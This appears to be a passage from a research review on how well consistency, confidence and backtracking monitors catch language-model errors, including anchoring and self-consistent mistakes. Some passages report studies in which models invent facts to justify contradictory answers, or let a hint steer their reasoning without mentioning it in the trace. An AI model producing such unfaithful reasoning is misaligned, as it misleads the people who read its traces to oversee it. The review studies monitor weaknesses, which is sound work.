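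This is the closest human parallel to consistency without correctness, although there is no correct price for a noise. An observer who saw only one person's prices would find nothing wrong with them, and could tell that they were arbitrary only by comparing people who saw different numbers.

Attempts to reproduce the effect on prices have often found a weaker one. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found in 2012 that anchors had only very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The evidence that anchors influence factual estimates is stronger, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust findings about human decisions. The original experiments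 still show how arbitrary judgments can look orderly, but random numbers probably change what people will pay less easily than those experiments suggested.

### Numbers planted in prompts

Huang and colleagues introduced anchors in two ways. For 60 questions, they asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than some number before asking for the answer itself. One of these asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. For 40 others, they began with an irrelevant statement. In one, they said that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked what a pelican weighs.

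On the higher-or-lower questions, the average anchoring index for eleven models ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for a small Llama model. Five models were below the usual human range and two were slightly above it. But Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of each question's index, so random differences in either direction counted as anchoring, and the true averages are probably lower.

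The slot-machine numbers had less effect, at least on the larger models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) isolated the number's effect by comparing each slot-machine sentence with a version that had a string of Xs instead of the number. Llama 3.1 8B's estimates moved in the expected direction on 98 of 100 questions with a low anchor and 87 of 100 with a high one, but the average shifts were small (−0.035 and +0.042 on a normalised scale).

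Some newer models barely respond to numbers that the prompt describes as random. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, set anchors at 1.5 times the true answer and at the true answer divided by 1.5, and described them as the output of a random-number generator. On a logarithmic version of the index, the small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its estimates moved almost as far apart as the anchors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small scores, but a preliminary check suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol had already learned many of the answers, and a model that has learned an answer does not need the anchor to produce it.

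Capable models are more susceptible to anchoring when the number looks like part of the task. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, had seven models make management decisions on a numbered scale, with and without an anchor. All seven moved towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the scale's length.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) studied eight models that grade written answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note describing the answer as a revision and giving its previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. The note lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, though for two of them the drop was less than 0.1 points. These shifts aren't necessarily irrational, since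 the models weren't told that the previous score was random. Describing the answer as a revision may also have contributed to the shifts.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then examined the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to different scores for one piece of creative writing. Without the note, the model gave a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5 and 7% to one beginning with 4. With the note, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%. The anchor changed the score and removed most of the variation in its first digit, so a consistency-based monitor would have rated the anchored score as more reliable. A higher sampling temperature would probably not help, because the average effect on the eight models was similar at temperatures from 0 to 2.

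#### Whether the trace mentions the anchor

Huang and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for mentions of the anchor and found more of them on questions where the anchor had a clear effect. A supervisor who reads traces might therefore notice some cases of anchoring.

A hint can also change the reasoning without appearing in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a model that was asked whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. At first the model answered no, writing that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back. After the researchers added a hint attributed to a professor, it answered yes, writing that mercury's low viscosity would let the coin move with the flow. The second answer is better, since most coins float on mercury, but the new trace did not mention the hint, so a reader would not know what had prompted the answer.

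#### Whether reasoning and warnings help

Reasoning models were among the least anchored in Huang and colleagues' tests. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that, as buyers, they also resisted a seller's opening price better than other models. But reasoning models differ from other models in more than their reasoning, so these comparisons don't show that the reasoning itself helped.

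Kraishan addressed this by varying how much the same model reasoned, and found no reduction in anchoring with more reasoning. However, the range was narrow, with Claude Haiku 4.5 averaging at most 620 tokens of reasoning and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120. Only five of the test items involved anchors. Asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift on all five, but only by about a tenth, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

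Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two further remedies on GPT-4.1. When it graded one summary, the note about a previous score lowered its grade by 0.43 points. Telling the model to reason step by step increased this gap to 0.63, mostly because the grade without the note went up. Telling it to disregard earlier scores did not reduce the gap, which was 0.46.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages. Adding a wrong label to the prompt cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but when the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74% with or without the label. A warning may therefore be worth trying, but removing the irrelevant information is safer.

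### Whether the mechanisms match

Insufficient adjustment poorly describes a model that answers without writing any reasoning, because the model shows no steps away from the anchor. Selective recall fits better, since a high number in the prompt might make facts associated with high values more likely to appear. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a partial analogy.

To find the source of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, they disrupted its internal activations and restored them one place at a time to see which ones recovered the original answer. The activations for the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the earlier layers. This shows roughly where the anchor influences the model, but not whether the model is recalling facts that fit the anchor. Simple copying could produce the same result, and Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 looks more like copying than like a person's partial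 adjustment.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports that higher anchors generally raised the estimates of six small models. But a larger shift in the estimates did not always come with a larger calculated contribution from the anchor to the answers' probabilities. Similar behaviour may therefore have different causes, even among models.

A planted anchor also differs from a first step that the model wrote itself. Sanz-Guerrero (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, reports that models become less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's, so the same text can evidently have different effects depending on who appears to have written it. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested how the confidence of three leading models changes when they build on their own earlier answers,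 and found that the pattern differed between them. Experiments with planted numbers are therefore only indirect evidence about how a model treats its own mistakes.

The difference also matters for repeated sampling, because a model's own first step can change from one sample to the next, while a planted anchor is in the prompt every time. The anchor therefore influences every sample, just as a shared anchor influenced all the bidders in one of Ariely and colleagues' auctions.

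### Varying the anchor

Since resampling keeps the anchor in place, a tester has to change or remove it. Suppose the pharmacist asks a model how many boxes of a drug to order for next month. The prompt contains patchy sales records and a line left over from another product's order form, "Previous estimate: 90 boxes". In ten samples, the model's answers are all between 76 and 80. The test has four steps:

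1. List any numbers, suggested answers or earlier results in the prompt that the question doesn't need. Here, that is the previous estimate.
2. Write versions of the prompt that differ only in that detail. One keeps the estimate of 90, one changes it to 30, and one replaces it with "not available".
3. Run each version ten times, in separate conversations so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
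4. Compare the medians of the different versions with the spread of answers within each.

The results might look like this:

| Previous estimate in the prompt | Lowest answer | Median answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43 | 45 | 47 |
| Not available | 48 | 60 | 73 |
| 90 | 76 | 78 | 80 |

The anchoring index is (78 − 45) ÷ (90 − 30), or 0.55. With either anchor, the ten answers are within four boxes of one another, but the two medians are 33 boxes apart. Without an anchor, the answers range over 25 boxes, which suggests that the sales records don't determine the answer very well. A monitor that compared only the original ten samples would have missed this uncertainty.

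The test must include a version without an anchor. In the creative-writing test, GPT-4.1's probabilities hardly changed as the previous score rose from 1.0 to 3.9, but adding any of these scores lowered the average grade by 0.64 points. A tester who compared only high and low anchors would have calculated an index near zero and concluded that the previous score had no effect.

A large anchoring index isn't always a fault, because a competent colleague's earlier estimate is worth taking into account. Jhang's experiment separates justified influence from bias by presenting the same number once as random and once as coming from a reliable source. A model that uses evidence well should respond more to the number from the reliable source, unless it already knows the answer.

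A small index doesn't mean the answer is right, either. If the model misreads "every other day" as "every day", it may answer "three boxes" whatever stray numbers the tester adds. The result can also depend on how the tester words the anchor and how far it is from the likely answer. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* describes 2,430 versions of a single anchoring experiment to show how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions. A tester should therefore try several anchors and wordings before deciding that an answer doesn't depend on them.

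## Monitors that compare answers or measure confidence

Most monitors that compare a model's answers keep the prompt fixed and draw new samples, so they can't detect an error that the prompt or the training data produces every time. Agreement between samples is still evidence that an answer is right, but drawing more samples can strengthen that evidence only up to a limit, which depends on how many errors the model repeats. Monitors that measure confidence are better at detecting repeated errors, but they still detect them less reliably than errors that vary between samples.

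### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the best-known measure of disagreement, which Farquhar and colleagues later developed. It scores a question in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether one answer, read in the context of the question, implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group when the question asks for France's capital. Each new answer is compared with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if it matches none.
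3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers and ln is the natural logarithm.

Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but simple counting worked about as well.

If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings score 2.30, the maximum. Ten identical answers score 0, whether right or wrong, so the pharmacist's ten replies of "three boxes" get the best possible score. A model that gave the right answer nine times and a wrong one once would score 0.33 and look less reliable.

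Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, while three alternatives scored about 0.69 or 0.70. These figures cover errors of every kind, so the method presumably does better than 0.79 on errors that vary and worse on those that repeat. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. The method can also flag correct answers. In one example, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as just 1998, and the software treated these as different answers.

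Two other methods rely on the same idea. Majority voting keeps the most common of several sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT compares a model's main answer with further samples and flags whatever they contradict. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* explains that this method assumes samples will agree on a fact the model has learned. When a model makes a self-consistent error, majority voting returns the error and SelfCheckGPT finds no contradiction.

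Some later work treats agreement as a sign of truth without this qualification. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, takes low semantic entropy to suggest "factual grounding". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls agreeing answers more trustworthy and recommends the method as a safety gate for clinical work. Agreeing answers are more trustworthy on average, but how much more depends on the model's mix of errors.

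### What agreement is worth

Suppose a model is sampled several times on each of 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly every time, gives varying wrong answers to 20, and gives the same wrong answer every time to the other 10. Its samples all agree on 80 questions, and 70 of those answers are right. An answer with full agreement is therefore 87.5% likely to be right, compared with 70% for an answer picked without checking for agreement.

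Extra samples help only by removing chance matches among the answers that vary. If the model picks at random from five wrong answers on each of those 20 questions, the figures are:

| Samples per question | Varying errors that agree by chance, per 100 questions | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 86.6% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 87.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 87.5% |

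The ceiling hardly moves if a better model makes fewer varying errors but just as many repeated ones. Tan and colleagues found roughly this trend on short factual questions. If the better model gets 80 of 100 questions right, varies on 10 and repeats an error on 10, its agreed answers are right 88.9% of the time. Checking for agreement then adds only 8.9 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for the weaker model. If the varying errors disappeared, the samples would agree on every question and the check would catch no errors.

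#### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem in witness testimony. In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that a story can become highly probable when several unreliable witnesses tell it independently. The argument matters to coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by fitting together.

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness is then six times as likely to name Smith if Smith is guilty (40%) as if Smith is innocent (6.7%). Each independent report against Smith therefore multiplies the odds of guilt, initially 1:9, by six. The probability of guilt rises from 10% to 40% after one report, 80% after two and 96% after three.

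This works only if each witness is better than chance. If the witnesses pick names at random, Smith's probability of guilt stays at 10% however many of them agree. *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) finds that Lewis was essentially correct on this point. The witnesses must also be independent. If the second and third merely repeat what the first said, the probability stays at 40%.

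Even with independent witnesses, a more coherent story isn't always more credible. Bovens and Hartmann proved in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that when sources are independent and partly reliable, no general ranking of stories by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent one deserves more belief, other things being equal. Still, experiments cited in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning* (Schubert and Olsson, 2013) suggest that jurors base their verdicts on whichever account of events is most coherent.

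A model's samples are independent in the sense that the software draws each one separately, but they all come from the same probability distribution, so they share any mistake built into it. If the right answer is two boxes and the first sample gives three, the next is much more likely to give three as well. Drawing ten samples therefore shows how stable the answer is but adds little evidence about whether it is correct.

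Agreement can be evidence even without independence. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* defends coherentism by pointing out that the objections assume witnesses are independent once the truth is fixed. Without that assumption, agreement supports a claim as long as witnesses are more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false. The model in the example meets this condition, since its samples always agree when it is right but only a third of the time when it is wrong. Agreement therefore triples the odds that the model is right, from 70:30 to 210:30, which is again a probability of 87.5%. To interpret agreement, an operator needs to know how much more likely it is when the model is right than when it is wrong, and can estimate this only by testing the model on questions with known answers.

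### Monitors tested on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues used their matched sets of self-consistent and varying errors to test whether other monitors have the same weakness as semantic entropy. They compared semantic entropy with token probability, P(True) (the probability the model gives that its own answer is true) and probes. They used Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows each monitor's average AUROC over four models and two datasets, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

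| Monitor | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.12 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.10 |

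Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best on varying errors and the worst on self-consistent ones. Its failure follows from its definition. If every self-consistent error scores zero, the AUROC is half the share of correct answers that also score zero. Mistral's 0.36 on science questions would then mean that the monitor's samples disagreed for about 27% of the model's correct answers. Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, presumably because the monitor drew its own ten samples and a few of the errors varied across them.

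The drop for token probability is also partly by construction, because a model is unlikely to give the same answer sixteen times unless that answer is very probable. The answer's probability may still be spread over several wordings.

The definition doesn't require P(True) or the probes to do worse, so their drops are an empirical finding about these models. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations may not contain enough information to identify self-consistent errors, and they improved the results by adding a second model's activations. Still, the better probe gives a self-consistent error a higher score than a correct answer about four times out of five. That is useful, but an operator whose users ask new kinds of questions should expect a score closer to the weaker probe's.

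Mistakes in the datasets could explain part of these drops. If a reference answer is wrong and a model gives the correct answer all sixteen times, the experiment will count that answer as a self-consistent error, even though a good monitor should not flag it. Tan and colleagues checked 300 answers, but they seem to have tested whether the marking was accurate, not whether the reference answers were.

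Low entropy can mislead in other ways. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained to admit ignorance can produce "I don't know" with as little token-level entropy as a fact they know well. When users ask for citations, wrong answers tend to have lower entropy than correct ones, and only an external lookup helps.

### Comparing traces and related questions

Comparing the reasoning in a set of samples as well as the answers can give a monitor more information. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give the example of a small reasoning model asked where a company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of its four answers were New York, but one trace was about Smith Barney, another about Procter & Gamble and "Smith & Nance", and another about Ogilvy. The agreement on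 New York hid the model's failure to identify which company the question meant.

Their detector, RACE, adds four scores. These measure how much the traces contradict one another, how much the answers vary, how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers, and how much of the original reasoning is lost when another model condenses it to the essential steps. RACE performed best overall among the detectors they tested. It should catch cases where the answers agree but the reasoning behind them differs, but the pharmacist's ten traces all contain the same reasoning.

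Changing the question can expose some errors that resampling repeats. The simplest change is to reword it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under an equivalent wording from errors that recur under every wording tested. An error that disappears shows that the model could produce the right answer without any new information. (The paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations", almost the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' use of the word.)

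#### Reversed questions

A stronger test is to ask two questions whose answers constrain each other. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 7,400 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about properties such as the areas of places and the lengths of books. They asked each question separately, ten times. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, even if it gives a coherent argument for each answer.

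In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes in all 25 samples, and when the researchers swapped the films, it answered yes in 23 of 25. The model made both answers look reasonable by giving one of the films different release dates. A monitor that compared answers to only one of the two questions would have found little or no disagreement.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no across the group of similar questions, and its answers to the question it did worse on had to fit that lean. By this standard, 19.6% of pairs were unfaithful for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 5.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These are older models, and the pairs were deliberately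 close comparisons, so the percentages don't estimate how often current models contradict themselves in ordinary use.

More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had its lowest rate, 3.2%, with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, compared with about 7.4% at 64,000 tokens. With the smaller budget, it gave no clear answer at least once on 55% of the questions, compared with 14% with the larger one. The lower rate therefore came partly from the model declining to answer where it invented a reason when it reasoned for longer.

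The researchers read the traces for 227 pairs to see how the models supported incompatible answers. In most models, the most common method was to change the facts, as with the release dates. Others changed the standard of comparison, for instance by using the area of the city proper to argue that a city was smaller and a wider area to argue that it was larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking usually gave the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse its final yes-or-no answer.

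Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer before producing reasons for it. As evidence, they report that probes could partly detect this leaning before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that rewording a question might instead change which facts the model recalls. Either way, a monitor can show that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one.

The test fails if the error carries over to the second question. A model that has learned a false release date can use it consistently in both directions. The pharmacist could check the answer "three boxes" by asking how long three boxes last at two tablets every other day. If the model reads the schedule correctly this time, it will answer 180 days, which conflicts with its earlier claim that the patient needs three boxes for 84 days. If it misreads the schedule again, it will answer 90 days, which fits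 the earlier claim even though both answers are wrong.

#### Commitments made earlier in a conversation

In a long conversation, an answer can also conflict with something the model has already accepted. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) studies this with DRIFT-Bench, a set of scheduling, seating and logic puzzles. Over four to ten turns, the user adds conditions such as "Bob is not on Tuesday", and the model must give a complete new answer each time.

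Software extracts the conditions into a ledger, and a logic solver checks the ledger and the model's answer. If the conditions can't all hold at once, Kawada calls this a contradiction. If they can, but the model's answer breaks one of them by putting Bob on Tuesday, Kawada calls it "satisfiable drift". A check only for conflicts within the ledger would miss drift.

Kawada tested four open-weight models on 816 problems. In the main method, the system told the model what was wrong and let it try again up to twice. Drift made up 98% to 100% of the remaining errors. For the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, those errors were 2,115 cases of drift and two contradictions. The same model's accuracy fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

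The imbalance partly reflects how Kawada built the test. The users' conditions never conflict, so the ledger could become contradictory only if it contained a condition that the user hadn't set. The percentages come only from the method with retries, although contradictions were rare on first attempts too. DRIFT-Bench therefore doesn't show how common drift is relative to contradiction in general, but it does show that an answer can violate a consistent record.

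Drift is more tractable than most coherent errors because software can easily detect it by checking the answer against the ledger. Correcting it is harder. After the system reported a broken condition, Qwen3-8B produced a correct answer only 4% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 33% of the time.

#### Models that check their own work

Operators often ask a model to review its own output, which is only useful if the model applies the same standards both times. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured whether models do this, using twelve tests on ten models. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. In another, the model lists the attributes of an example, then judges whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 wrote that a football pitch's six-yard line was clearly marked and strategically important, then rejected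 that description.

A rise of 0.2 in these consistency scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a medical mistake that doctors had confirmed.

This result is suggestive at best. It depends on differences between only ten models, and was only modestly significant (p = 0.036) once the researchers accounted for that. It also weakened substantially without one of the twelve tests, which measures whether a model will write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it. The researchers could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, because a model that approved whatever it had written would look consistent on many of the tests without applying any concept well. The finding is a good reason not to choose a model for medical work just because it agrees with itself. It is less relevant to semantic entropy,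 which compares several answers to the same question.

### Stated confidence

The least demanding monitor is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes one response and doesn't require the model's internal probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Recent experiments suggest that the number a model gives reflects how likely it is to stick with an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

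In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The first prompt did not mention this choice. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the confidence rating, one for predicting the choice and one for predicting whether the answer was correct. Across eight models, the AUROC for the choice averaged 0.16 higher. For the four reasoning models, it was higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

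This gap could arise simply because a model withholds any answer whose confidence falls below some cutoff. Confidence would then predict the choice very well, even if it were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran took the four models without extended reasoning and removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to contain something unrelated to the evidence for the answer.

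In those four models, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The reasoning models did not show this pattern, and stated confidence did better in four of the seven available comparisons. One likely reason is that much of a reasoning model's uncertainty appears during the trace, so the probability of the final answer token captures only part of it. Stated confidence is therefore more useful in reasoning models, despite its faults.

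*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why a model's confidence rating depends on which answer it has committed to. The researchers asked for the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden, and the model wrongly answered "architect". They then replaced this with other answers, including "politician", "priest" and "board game", and measured the model's confidence in each. Confidence fell by a similar amount whether the replacement was right, plausible but wrong, or absurd. The internal components that produced the rating responded to whether the model had chosen the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer was true.

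A model's stated confidence also depends on how the question is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) measured how often a model expressed certainty when it should have been uncertain. The rate was 14% when the model answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number from a scale. An operator who asks for a numerical score to set a threshold may therefore be choosing the least informative format. Raising the sampling temperature is unlikely to help, since *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* found that temperature barely affects stated confidence.

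#### Training models to state lower confidence

Developers can train a model to give better confidence ratings, but the usual reward has a weakness. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three small reasoning models on maths problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Ratings clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward

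reward = z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. In principle, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

Training improved calibration but not AUROC. The model shifted between a few high ratings until its average confidence was about right, without learning to rate wrong answers lower than right ones. On a harder maths test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, which can reward a low rating only when the model produces one, and these models rarely did.

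To address this, they teach the model to use a wider range of ratings before reinforcement learning begins. They sample fifty responses to each training question and score each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A response's target confidence is the average of its own score and the fraction of the fifty that were right. If 40% of the responses are right, the target is 0.7 for a right response and 0.2 for a wrong one. This step improved both calibration and AUROC with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that, after calibration training, most of a model's remaining errors came with low confidence.

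When all fifty responses to a question are wrong, every target is zero, so the training lowers confidence on the errors that agreement checks miss. This requires correct answers to the training questions. A higher overall AUROC doesn't show that the effect extends to self-consistent errors on new questions, because the gain could come entirely from errors that vary across responses. Testing this would require scoring the two kinds of error separately, as Tan and colleagues did.

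## Monitors that look for hedging and backtracking

A monitor can look for signs of doubt in a model's reasoning instead of asking the model how confident it is. How well this works depends on the task. On long mathematics problems, nearly all wrong traces contain visible doubt, but so do most right ones, so the monitor has to consider how much doubt there is and how late it appears. On visual questions, a trace's length and uncertainty can indicate errors that are no longer detectable from the final answer. On some logic problems, wrong traces contain hardly any backtracking, and such monitors are most likely to miss these errors.

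### What the monitors count

The simplest monitors count words from a list. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counted markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters of reasoning. This method takes almost no compute and needs only the text, but it can't separate the model's own doubt from doubt the model is describing. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, give an example where they interpret the words "might not be" as a sign of a model's uncertainty. The model is describing a classroom discussion about whether a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object, and it may have had no doubt about its own answer.

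A more elaborate method scores each segment of a trace. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, treat every line as a segment. They turn off extended thinking and have the model that wrote the trace classify each line as continuing, stalling, backtracking or exiting. Its confidence in "backtracking", from 0 to 100, is the severity score. In one trace, a routine check of whether a number is divisible by 17 scores 15, and "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps" scores 70. They do not validate these scores against human labels.

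Scored segments also show when a model revises its reasoning and how closely the revisions cluster. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi group backtracks into a burst if each starts within 500 words of the one before. If a trace backtracks at words 900, 6,000, 6,300 and 6,700, only the last three form a burst.

Other monitors don't use the wording. Trace entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over every token of the reasoning. It is high when the model often had several likely ways to continue. Semantic entropy compares finished answers. Trace length takes even less computation, since it requires only a word count.

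The pharmacist's model wrongly answers "three boxes" without expressing doubt. Suppose another sample says, "Wait, the prescription says every other day, so that's 42 days," and correctly answers "two boxes." A monitor that counts hesitation words would flag the second sample and miss the error in the first.

### Long mathematics problems

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied 6,000 traces from the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The model attempted 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, 100 times each. It was correct in 73.2% of its attempts at the 2024 problems and 64.5% of its attempts at the 2025 problems.

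Consider a rule that flags any trace with at least one moderate backtrack, meaning a severity score of at least 50 or 60. On the 2024 problems, it would flag about 98% of wrong traces and 78% of right ones. For the 3,000 traces from that year, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong traces** | 788 | 16 | 804 |
| **Right traces** | 1,713 | 483 | 2,196 |
| **All traces** | 2,501 | 499 | 3,000 |

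The rule catches nearly every error, but only 788 of its 2,501 flags, or about a third, are right. Picking traces at random would find errors 27% of the time. For a rule with only two outcomes, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of correct answers it passes. This rule's AUROC is (0.98 + 0.22) ÷ 2, or 0.60.

A supervisor learns more from the absence of backtracking, since 97% of the unflagged traces are right. But only about 16 wrong traces are unflagged, so the data provide very little evidence about errors made without backtracking. One reason there are so few is that wrong traces tend to be longer. The median wrong trace on the 2024 problems has 14,898 words and the median right one has 5,752, and it would be surprising if a model wrote 15,000 words on a hard problem without backtracking once.

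#### Early repairs and late bursts

The timing of backtracks is more useful to a monitor than their presence. Among traces with a moderate backtrack, the first typically came after about 2,500 words when the final answer was right and 3,500 when it was wrong. An early backtrack is therefore no reason for concern, and may be how the model reached the right answer.

Late revision is a worse sign. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi divided each trace into twenty equal parts to compare long and short traces at the same stage. In the last part, nearly 10% of the lines in wrong traces were moderate backtracks, compared with under 2% in right traces. Wrong traces also had more bursts, averaging about four compared with 1.2 in right traces, though longer traces have more room for them.

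Part of this result is unsurprising, because a model that is still backtracking when it stops has probably not solved the problem. A monitor also can't identify the last part of a trace until the model has finished. This is a problem for stopping a failing attempt early, but not for deciding whether to trust an answer.

#### Comparison with counting words

On finished traces, this monitor, which analyses revision, did not beat even a filter that only measures length. Discarding every 2024 trace longer than 12,000 words removed 30% of them and raised accuracy among the rest from 73.2% to 80.6%. A filter based on bursts removed 47% and raised accuracy to only 77.8%.

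The researchers report much larger gains for a version that acts while the model is still writing. After 2,000 words, it stopped 21.7% of the 2024 traces, and accuracy among the others was 73.5%. Discarding every trace longer than 2,000 words gave an accuracy of 10.0%. But 10.0% is exactly three problems in thirty, and the 2025 figure, 6.7%, is exactly two. These figures suggest that the researchers averaged accuracy over problems and counted a problem as zero if none of its traces survived. If so, the length limit scored badly because Qwen3-8B rarely finishes in 2,000 words, not because its short answers were wrong.

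The more relevant baseline is doing nothing, which gives 73.2%. The monitor stopped a fifth of the traces and improved on that by 0.3 points. The averaging may understate how well the monitor works, but there is no good evidence here that a monitor can detect a failing trace in its first 2,000 words.

Wrong traces were also longer and had more bursts in eleven other combinations of model and test. The difference was smaller on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.9 bursts in wrong traces and 0.7 in right ones. GPQA answers are multiple-choice and the traces are shorter, so the monitor has less evidence to use.

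### Backtracking and confidence

Traces that reach the right answer contain so much backtracking because reasoning models keep re-checking answers they have already found. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted how often three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer before they stopped reasoning. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one answer, but proposed it five to nine times on average. The same thing happened on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that these models get right about 95% of the time. A monitor that counts backtracks would flag many traces in which the model never changed its answer.

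Traces with two different answers contained roughly twice as many proposals, and those with three or more contained even more. Recording whether the answer changes might therefore be better than counting the word "wait", although a change can also be a successful correction.

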